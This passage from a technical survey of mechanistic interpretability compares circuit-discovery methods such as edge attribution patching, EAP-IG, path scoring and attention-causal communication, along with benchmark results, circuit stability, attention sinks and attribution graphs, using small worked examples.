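In the previous section's example, $B = 0.2A + 0.3C + 0.5W$, where $A$ copies $W$ and $C$ copies $A$. Changing $W$ from 1 to 0 changes $A$'s output by $-1$. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the message from $A$ to $B$ is 0.2, and with respect to the message from $A$ to $C$ it is 0.3. EAP multiplies each gradient by the change in $A$'s output, which gives estimated effects of $-0.2$ and $-0.3$. These match the path patching results because the example is linear.

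### Where a single gradient misleads

Suppose instead that a receiver computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and patching changes the sender's message $a$ from 0 to 3. The receiver's output rises from 0 to 2. But the output is flat at $a = 0$, so the gradient is 0 and EAP predicts no effect. If we start from the other prompt, where $a = 3$, the gradient is 1 and EAP predicts a change of 3 instead of 2.

We can correct this by averaging the gradient over the whole interval. It is 0 between 0 and 1, and 1 between 1 and 3, so

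$$\int_0^3 \frac{d}{da}\,\text{ReLU}(a-1)\,da = 0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 2.$$

This integral always equals the true change, because it adds up all the small changes along the path. In practice, we have to approximate it with a few points.

| Where we take the gradient | Average gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At 3 | 1 | 3 |
| At 0 and 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| At the middle of each fifth of the interval | 0.6 | 1.8 |
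| Everywhere from 0 to 3 | 2/3 | 2 |

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. One method's scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the other's ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP's estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects. The worst errors were on edges from the token embeddings. Nanda found that the approximation was decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

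EAP can also fail because of the choice of metric. ACDC's original metric was the relative entropy between the model's predictions with and without patching. This metric is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so every gradient there is zero and EAP cannot rank the edges. Syed and colleagues instead used metrics such as the logit difference.

Despite these errors, on two of three tasks EAP matched the circuits researchers had found by hand more closely than ACDC did. Finding a circuit requires only a rough ranking of edges. However, Syed and colleagues note that the hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

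### Averaging gradients between two prompts

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) applies this correction to a whole network. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran two versions, each with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs moves the token embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other, computes the receiver's gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the sender's difference. EAP-IG-activations instead moves the activations inside the network, one layer at a time. The total number of steps therefore grows with the number of layers, and GPT-2 small needs 60 instead of 5.

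Moving the input changes all activations together, whereas patching an edge changes only one message, so the two can give different results when messages interact. In an earlier example, $M$ copies $X$ and $Y = XM$. When $X$ goes from 0 to 1, the gradient of $Y$ with respect to its direct message from $X$ equals $M$, which also rises from 0 to 1. The gradient averages $\tfrac12$, so EAP-IG-inputs gives the edge from $X$ to $Y$ a score of $\tfrac12$, and the edge from $M$ to $Y$ gets the same score. The two scores add up to the total effect of 1, but patching either edge alone in the original run has no effect. Plain EAP correctly gives both edges a score of zero.

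All of these methods, including exact patching, score one edge at a time. Mueller and colleagues warn that these scores may poorly predict the effect of removing several edges together.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same models and prompts. Its tasks are the indirect object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The largest of its four language models is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

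The benchmark keeps the edges in a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ and gives every other edge its message from an altered prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge altered, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model. Mueller and colleagues test circuits with 0.1 per cent of the edges up to all of them, and summarise the results in two scores:

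$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk,$$

where $\mathcal{C}_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards edges that help the model do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the full model, and 0 is best.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used the benchmark. The table combines the paper's results on the indirect object task with baselines from Mueller and colleagues and from Brunello and colleagues.

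| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen 2.5, CMD | Qwen 2.5, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Bootstrapped selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
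| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

For any one series of circuits, CPR differs from 1 by at most CMD. Pairs such as a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30 must therefore come from different selections of edges, presumably those with the most helpful effects for CPR and those with the largest effects of either sign for CMD.

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a method that learns which edges to prune. Bootstrapped selection recomputes EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and drops edges whose scores have inconsistent signs. It did less well in some cases, such as multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

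Exact patching did poorly on Qwen even though it makes no linear approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method takes so much compute, or that the problem lies in scoring each edge separately.

More recent methods change how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested one of these, RelP, on the benchmark's five tasks in Llama 3.1, where it had the best CMD on three and the second-best on two. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can underrate a method that correctly identifies edges that hurt performance, because the method will include those edges in small circuits, which can lower faithfulness.

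An average over circuit sizes can also hide a failure at the size a researcher wants. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared methods on another task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent.

### Scoring whole paths

Brunello and colleagues' method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), scores complete paths from the input to the output. On a path that starts $a \to b \to c$, let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the components' original inputs and $f_a$, $f_b$ and $f_c$ their functions. If $x_a'$ is the input of $a$ on the altered prompt, the changes in their outputs are

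$$\Delta_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a), \quad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \quad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

Each change goes only to the next component on the path, and the last change is added to the input of the final logits, so the result is a path-specific effect.

There are far too many paths to test them all, so IPE starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only if the path's current effect exceeds a threshold. This relies on the assumption that a longer path cannot matter more than the part already found. The assumption fails if two longer paths share a final part and have opposite effects, because those effects can cancel and make the shared part seem unimportant.

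On the indirect object task, IPE recovered 97.5 per cent of the components in the circuit found by hand, but only 47.6 per cent of its edges. On the benchmark, it scored well for GPT-2 small and badly for Qwen, which has more layers and therefore many more paths. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges in Qwen. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so they gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths that use it. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether IPE identified the right paths.

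### Reducing the number of heads to test

Another option is to run exact path patching on fewer components. Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first removes attention heads using a score that multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference in its input activations between the two prompts. It keeps any heads that a standard pruning method would retain, then runs path patching on what is left.

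Across four models and five tasks, pruning reduced the search space by 56 per cent on average and cut the computation needed for path patching by about 60 to 93 per cent. The method covers only attention heads, and pruning can remove some that matter. When Andersen and colleagues used the new score to prune GPT-2 small to match the performance of path-patching circuits, the pruned network kept 86 per cent of the heads in those circuits. On the documentation task, the pruned network did better than the path-patching circuit even though it lacked some of that circuit's heads, so more than one set of heads could do the task.

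### What a faithful circuit leaves open

Faithfulness measures whether a subgraph as a whole reproduces the model's behaviour. In the example where $Y$ is 1 if either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is 1, a circuit with either edge or both has a faithfulness of 1. Adding an edge that has no effect would not lower the faithfulness. A circuit with 1 per cent of the 32,491 edges contains about 325, and a high score for the circuit is not evidence that each of them carries a message.

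Mueller and colleagues trained one model to implement a known circuit, so they could check individual edges. They measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where guessing would score about 0.5. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81 and EAP 0.73. EAP-IG-inputs, which had the best average performance on the other models, scored 0.71. Exact edge patching scored 0.28, so it usually ranked the circuit's edges below the others. This is only one artificial model, but it shows that ranking edges by the true effect of patching them can be a poor way to recover a circuit.

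Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the parts left out of the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a circuit for the indirect object task with 371 of the 528 components in Llama 3.2 1B. The circuit scored perfectly in a patching test but recovered only 35 per cent of the behaviour when the researchers set everything outside it to zero.

A high edge score also doesn't show what information the edge carries. In the example of the name and the tense, $A$ stores both but $B$ reads only the tense. If the two prompts differ in both, the edge from $A$ to $B$ gets a high score, and a researcher studying names could wrongly conclude that it carries the name. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary text. If some examples of a repeated pattern also involve arithmetic, the circuit for repetition may include parts that do arithmetic, and checking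 the circuit's accuracy will not reveal them.

### How much the scores vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much edge scores depend on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds more variation.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. But a method has to set a threshold for keeping edges, and many edges may lie close to it.

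Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They drew new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (a bootstrap), found a circuit for each, and averaged the overlap over three models and three tasks. The mean was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. The bootstrap figure may be lower because resampling repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the original prompts.

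The choice of settings also affected which edges were found. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, seven configurations of EAP and its variants produced circuits for a task about choosing a later year. One circuit had 10 edges and shared only three with the 28-edge reference circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on about the same share of prompts, 20 and 19 per cent. However, the index is also lower when circuits differ in size. Another circuit had 16 edges and an index of 0.571, which is possible only if all 16 were in the reference circuit.

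The comparison for the indirect object task is less informative because the circuits were not good explanations of the model. They had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed, even though the names should not matter for the task. But some of the variation may be real. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits and that researchers should analyse them separately. It also proposes CEAP, a method whose circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's under resampling and were about as faithful.

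Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They acknowledge that their index could miss a stable core inside a changing circuit because it treats all edges alike.

### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Asiaee proposes a way to state how uncertain such results are. The researcher first specifies which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and defines a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The target is the average score over that whole population. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability $1 - \delta$ that the measured average is within $\varepsilon$ of the target when

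$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this requires 738 tests.

The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true average at once, for every $n$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A simple version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points:

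$$\text{margin}_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single check planned in advance.

A narrower version of the interval comes from imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The interval therefore excludes any value against which the gambler has done so. Unlike the simple version, this one becomes narrower when the scores vary little.

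Asiaee tested both versions on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Each test ran the model on the altered prompt but gave a group of heads their original activations. The score was the share of the original logit difference that this restored, clipped to between 0 and 1. For a group of 13 heads, the average was 0.972. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the average was at least 0.90, and the simple method needed 1,875. After 2,000 tests, the betting method's margin was about 0.005.

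If we test many edges and report the best ones, we also have to allow for edges that score well by chance. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of edges. For all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, Hoeffding's formula then requires 2,816 tests per edge instead of 738, or about 91 million in total. EAP would take much less computation, but the intervals would cover the average EAP score, not the true effect it approximates.

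The guarantee also applies only to the chosen interventions. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified network by swapping some of its activations for those from another image. The simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each activation had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

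Asiaee also distinguishes a reliable estimate from a correct explanation. In GPT-2 small, a group of three heads had an average recovery of 0.964, and 110 tests were enough to show that the average was at least 0.90. The certificate for 13 heads is therefore no evidence that the other ten are necessary.

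## Finding what is sent, and what only directs attention

A head in GPT-2 small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, and a later head may use only a small part of it. Path patching replaces the whole vector, so a large effect doesn't show which part mattered. The later head can also use what it reads either to determine which positions it attends to, through its queries and keys, or to determine what it copies from those positions, through its values.

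Let $x_d$ be the stream at the destination, where the head writes, and $x_s$ the stream at a source position it can read. The head computes

$$\text{score}_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \text{output}_d = \sum_s A_{ds}\, O x_s.$$

Here $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$ combines the query and key weights, and $O$ combines the value and output weights. The softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $A_{ds}$.

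Suppose a head reads two positions with values 1 and 0 and gives them attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its output is 0.9. If an earlier component changes a key and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the output falls to 0.2. If the component instead changes the first value to 0, the output falls to 0. But if both positions held the value 1, the output would be 1 however the head divided its attention between them.

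The circuit that identifies the indirect object uses both routes. The S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' queries, which affect where the Name Movers attend, and the name passes through the Name Movers' values.

### Composition scores

Elhage and colleagues defined composition scores, which measure from the weights alone how well one head's output fits what a later head reads. Let $O_1$ belong to the earlier head, and $\Omega_2$ and $O_2$ to the later one. The scores for its queries, keys and values are

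$$\frac{\|O_1^\top \Omega_2\|}{\|O_1\|\,\|\Omega_2\|}, \qquad \frac{\|\Omega_2 O_1\|}{\|\Omega_2\|\,\|O_1\|}, \qquad \frac{\|O_2 O_1\|}{\|O_2\|\,\|O_1\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. All three lie between 0 and 1. If the key score is zero, nothing the earlier head writes can directly change the later head's keys.

As with virtual weights, a high score shows only that the two heads could communicate, because the score is the same even on prompts where the earlier head sends nothing.

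A low score doesn't rule out communication either. Suppose the earlier head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and the later head's keys read 64 directions equally strongly, but the two sets share only one direction. The key score is then 1/64, or about 0.016, which is lower than the 0.036 or so that two random sets of 64 directions would typically score in a 768-dimensional stream. But a message along the shared direction would reach the later head at full strength.

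*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) makes a similar objection to *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), an earlier study of communication between layers that relied mostly on composition scores. Franco and Crovella found that the directions a head uses depend on the input, which a score based only on weights cannot reflect.

### The directions behind an attention score

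Franco and Crovella's own method starts from the singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix, which writes $\Omega$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{score}_{ds} = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s).$$

The directions $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each term of the score is large only if the destination has a large component along $u_k$ and the source has one along the matching $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms.

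To find the terms that matter, the method treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. Suppose the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which add up to a full score of 8.5. The last four add up to −0.5, and including the 3 would make the sum positive. The 6 and the 3 are therefore the signal, and their sum of 9 is close to the full score.

They applied this to 256 prompts from the indirect object task, whenever a head gave more than half its attention to one position. A head typically used 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used just one term. Head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, used many, as we would expect of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

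To trace a signal back, they project each earlier head's output onto the chosen directions. If $o$ is what an earlier head wrote at the destination and $S$ is the set of signal terms, its contribution is

$$\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^\top o,$$

with $v_k$ in place of $u_k$ for a contribution at the source. They keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70 per cent of the total, then repeat the procedure for those heads.

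Tracing from the three Name Movers produced a graph that broadly agreed with the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent edges, 52 per cent of the heads in the graph belonged to that circuit, and the graph contained 69 per cent of the circuit's heads. One head in the graph but not in the circuit, 2.8, attends to the verb and feeds both head 4.11 and the S-Inhibition head 8.6. The method did not trace MLPs.

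Their circuit disagreed with the earlier one, and either could be wrong, so they also intervened on the edges. They subtracted the signal from the stream or added a second copy of it, and compared the effects with those of the same change along other singular directions of the receiving head. A local intervention changed only that head's input, as in path patching, while a global one changed the sender's output for every later component. For almost all the edges they tested, subtracting the signal lowered the logit difference and adding to it raised it. After a local intervention, the cosine similarity between the old and new streams was generally above 0.999, so a very small part of the stream could affect the answer.

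*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) derives conditions under which a network's features line up with the singular vectors of its weights, and confirms predictions from the theory in GPT-2 and Pythia. Several features can each match a different singular vector only if they are nearly at right angles to one another. Otherwise, a single singular vector may mix features, and intervening on it will then change more than one of them.

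### What attention-causal communication proves

An attention weight depends on how a position's score compares with the scores of other positions. A signal that raises every score equally has no effect on attention, even though the 2024 method would count it. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, for which the head would not have attended to a position if those components had not written to that subspace.

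Their linear substitute for softmax, called relative attention, subtracts the average of the other scores:

$$c_{ds} = \text{score}_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{j \neq s} \text{score}_{dj},$$

where $d$ is the number of positions the head can read. If a position receives more than the equal share $1/d$ of attention, its relative attention is positive. The converse is false. With scores of 2, 3 and −5, the first position has a relative attention of $2-(-1) = 3$ but an attention weight of only 0.27, less than one third.

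Franco and Crovella tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They report that the circuits it found matched the first published ones about as well as circuits from ACDC, edge attribution patching and edge pruning. Unlike those methods, it needed no altered prompts and ran the model only once per prompt.

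*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced the linear substitute with the softmax itself. This version, ACC++, treats each pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction as a separate candidate. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, the token embeddings, 108 heads and 9 MLPs give 7,552 candidates on each side of the score. ACC++ ranks these by an integrated gradient of the attention weight, then removes the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 times the equal share $1/d$.

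For signals at the source, it removes what a component wrote in the chosen direction from every position the head can read, because those positions compete for attention. The search is greedy, so it may not find the smallest set, but it left out many edges that the 2025 method had included.

| Task | Model | Average edges, 2025 method | Average edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
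| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gender of pronoun | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| Gender of pronoun | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Gender of pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

The abstract of the 2025 paper claims a "provable causal relationship to attention patterns". The claim is justified because the scores are an exact sum of the candidates' contributions, so we can calculate what the attention weight would be without any group of them. ACC++ also removes contributions only at the input of the receiving head, so the effect on that head's attention is direct.

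The claim does not extend to the model's answer, because a head can attend elsewhere and still write the same thing, as in the example with two equal values, and later components may not use what it writes. Effects on the answer need a separate experiment, such as the one Franco and colleagues ran on the indirect object task. Removing or strengthening ACC++ signals changed performance substantially, while random signals had much weaker effects.

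Every traced edge ends in a head's queries or keys, so a component that supplies only the content a head copies gets no edge, however important that content is to the answer. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

Within these limits, the signals can show what a connection carries. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts in which it was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

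The descriptions suggest that one Name Mover, head 9.9, relies on different signals depending on the order of the names. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A map of which heads communicate might not show this difference.

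### Changing values and attention separately

Attention sinks show why the two routes need separate experiments. A sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible functions. A head whose attention weights must add up to one can keep its output near zero by attending to a sink whose value is close to zero. Alternatively, the sink can have an ordinary value, which the head adds to every position that attends to the sink.

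Fesser and colleagues found both types in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They first sorted the sinks by the size of their values and by how similar the resulting updates were across positions. They then changed either a sink's value or the attention to that sink and measured the effect on the patches in the final layer.

| Intervention | What changes | Sink with a near-zero value | Sink that sends a shared update |
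|---|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Value | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value, or one from another image | Value | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use the value of an ordinary position | Value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Attention | Large effect | Large effect |

Attention knockout blocks attention to a position, which raises the weights on the others. This can change a head's output a lot even when the blocked position's value is near zero. Suppose an attention sink has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.9, and two other positions each have a value of 4 and a weight of 0.05. The head's output is 0.4. Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, but blocking attention to it raises the other two weights to 0.5 each and the output to 4. Someone who only blocked attention could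 wrongly conclude that the sink had been sending important information.

When sinks have a shared update, the later layers depend on it, but a value from another image works almost as well as the original. The update therefore carries little information about the particular image in the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested.

They found the opposite in a small transformer trained to add a rotated copy of one token to every position. They gave the network a separate pathway for information shared by all positions and used a training penalty to encourage the network to use it. Replacing the pathway's contents with those from another example changed the output in nearly the direction expected from the difference between the two tokens (cosine similarity 0.89), which showed that this pathway did carry information about the input.

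### Attribution graphs

Singular directions come from the weights of one head, whereas attribution graphs trace features learned from the network's activations. Anthropic (2025) describes these graphs as interpretable causal graphs of a transformer's forward pass. The features belong to a separate replacement model, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs with few features active at a time. Each feature has one vector that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it.

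On a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus constants and error terms for what the replacement model fails to reproduce. Let $a_f$ be the activation of an earlier feature, $w_f$ the vector it writes, and $r_g$ the vector with which a later feature reads. Leaving out the frozen scaling factors, the edge between them is

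$$a_f\, r_g^\top w_f \quad \text{at the same position, or} \quad a_f\, A_{ds}\, r_g^\top O w_f \quad \text{through one attention head.}$$

This is the connection strength from the first section, as Ameisen and colleagues define it. If the activation is 3, the frozen attention weight is 0.8 and $r_g^\top O w_f$ is 0.5, the connection strength is 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2.

Freezing the attention leaves out any effect the feature has on the head's attention weights. If we halve the feature's activation, the graph predicts that its contribution will fall to 0.6. But if the feature also helps to raise the attention weight, halving its activation might lower that weight to 0.4, and the contribution would then fall to $1.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

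Anthropic's 2025 update fills this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If feature $i$ is active at the destination with activation $a_i$, and feature $j$ at the source with activation $b_j$, their contribution to the score is

$$a_i\, b_j\, (w_i^\top \Omega\, w_j).$$

This explains why a head attends to a position, alongside the edges that show what it copies. However, a large contribution to a score may not increase attention if competing positions receive the same contribution. Another approach in the Transformer Circuits Thread replaces the attention layer itself with multitoken transcoders, which learn a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns for each feature. Each feature can combine work spread across several heads, but its attention pattern still comes from the original model.

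To check a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model by adding a multiple of $w_f$ to the stream. They then compare the effects on later features and the output with the graph's predictions. They can freeze the attention patterns, which tests the edges as the graph defines them, or let the patterns respond to the change, which tests whether the predictions hold when the model runs normally.

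This check is necessary because a replacement model can produce the right outputs from the wrong inputs. In the running example from the first section, $A$ and $W$ are equal on every input. A replacement for $B$ trained on these activations could read $W$ and still predict perfectly, even if the original reads only $A$. Changing $A$ in the original network would reveal the mistake. Error terms would not reveal it, because the replacement makes no error on ordinary inputs. Franco and colleagues also point to evidence that learned features can be unstable and may not be uniquely determined. They object that the training uses only the activations and not the network's weights.

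### When patching a direction activates an unused route

Intervening on a direction can be misleading because the patch can combine a normally inactive route with information that the network stores but does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), which Franco and colleagues cite as documenting a weakness of patching.

Suppose that a message $M$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and that a component has three activations, with the output depending on two of them:

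$$p = M, \qquad q = 0, \qquad r = M, \qquad Y = r + 2q.$$

The message reaches the output through $r$. The network never uses $p$, and $q$ would affect the output if it changed, but it never varies. Patching either $p$ or $q$ alone between prompts with different messages therefore has no effect.

We can also patch the direction that combines $p$ and $q$ equally. When $M = 1$, the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$. Replacing only their component along this direction with its value for $M = -1$ changes them to $(0, -1, 1)$. The output falls from 1 to $-1$, as it would if we had changed the message. But the patch used the difference in $p$ to change $q$, which stays at zero on every normal input, so this result does not show that the network keeps the message along this direction.

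One reply is that a real message can also lie partly along directions that later components do not use. In this example, changing $M$ moves the activations along the direction that combines $p$ and $r$ equally. Patching that direction also changes the output to $-1$, even though the network does not use $p$. So an unused part is not enough reason to dismiss the result. A better test is to patch only the part that later components use. Patching $r$ alone still changes the output to $-1$, but patching $q$ alone does not change it.

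The risk is smaller for a local intervention on the singular directions of a query-key matrix. The receiving head reads these directions, which are at right angles, so removing one removes only that direction's term in the head. A global intervention lacks this protection because other components may read the same part of the stream along different directions. If we remove the combined direction of $p$ and $q$ from $(1, 0, 1)$ for every later component, the activations become $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1)$ and the output falls to 0. A small change to the stream can still cause this problem, because a normally inactive route may respond strongly to it.

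## Real messages that show no effect

A patch can produce an effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The opposite error is also possible: a patch can have no effect even though the receiver depends on what the sender provides. Suppose that two components both have the value 1 and that a receiver takes the larger of the two:

$$A = 1, \qquad B = 1, \qquad Y = \max(A, B).$$

Removing either one by setting it to 0 leaves $Y$ at 1 because of the other, as in the earlier example where ACDC kept only one of two edges. This is redundancy. In a backup arrangement, $B$ instead responds to $A$:

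$$A = 1, \qquad B = 1 - A, \qquad Y = \max(A, B).$$

Normally $B$ is 0, and $Y$ gets its value entirely from $A$. But when we remove $A$, $B$ rises to 1 and $Y$ again stays the same.

| Intervention | $Y$ with redundancy | $Y$ with backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $A$ and let $B$ respond | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $A$ and hold $B$ at its original value | 1 | 0 |
| Remove $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

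In the backup case, holding $B$ at its original value reveals the message from $A$, because $B$ can no longer replace it. Removing $A$ has a natural direct effect of $-1$, but its indirect effect and total effect are both 0, so an experimenter who measured only the total effect would conclude that $A$ sends nothing. With redundancy, the original value of $B$ is already enough to keep $Y$ at 1, so we have to remove both $A$ and $B$ to see an effect.

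### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers know these cases as problems for the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 version, one event depends causally on another if both happen and the first would not have happened without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recounts an example from Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by Lewis's test neither throw caused it to break. This is called overdetermination and corresponds to redundancy. In the case that corresponds to backup, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown.

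Mueller argues that interpretability research inherited these problems when it adopted the counterfactual test. Researchers usually change one component at a time and keep those whose effect exceeds a threshold, so they systematically miss components that duplicate one another. This can also happen when the components take continuous values. Suppose a receiver adds two inputs of 4 and passes the sum through a logistic function, which levels off near 1, giving an output of 0.9997. Removing one input lowers the output by only 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.5.

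One objection is that activations are continuous, so a duplicated component should still have some measurable effect. Mueller replies that thresholds discard small effects. These omissions may also be biased, because networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks often add up rather than duplicate one another.

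He considers preemption better established, citing the backup heads in GPT-2 small. He says ablation reveals the primary component but misses the backup until the primary is removed. This is true only when the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, as in the table, removing components one at a time reveals neither.

### When effects do not carry through a chain

Mueller's other argument is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Let $R$ be 1 if the boulder falls, $D = R$ be 1 if the hiker ducks, and

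$$S = \max(1 - R,\, D)$$

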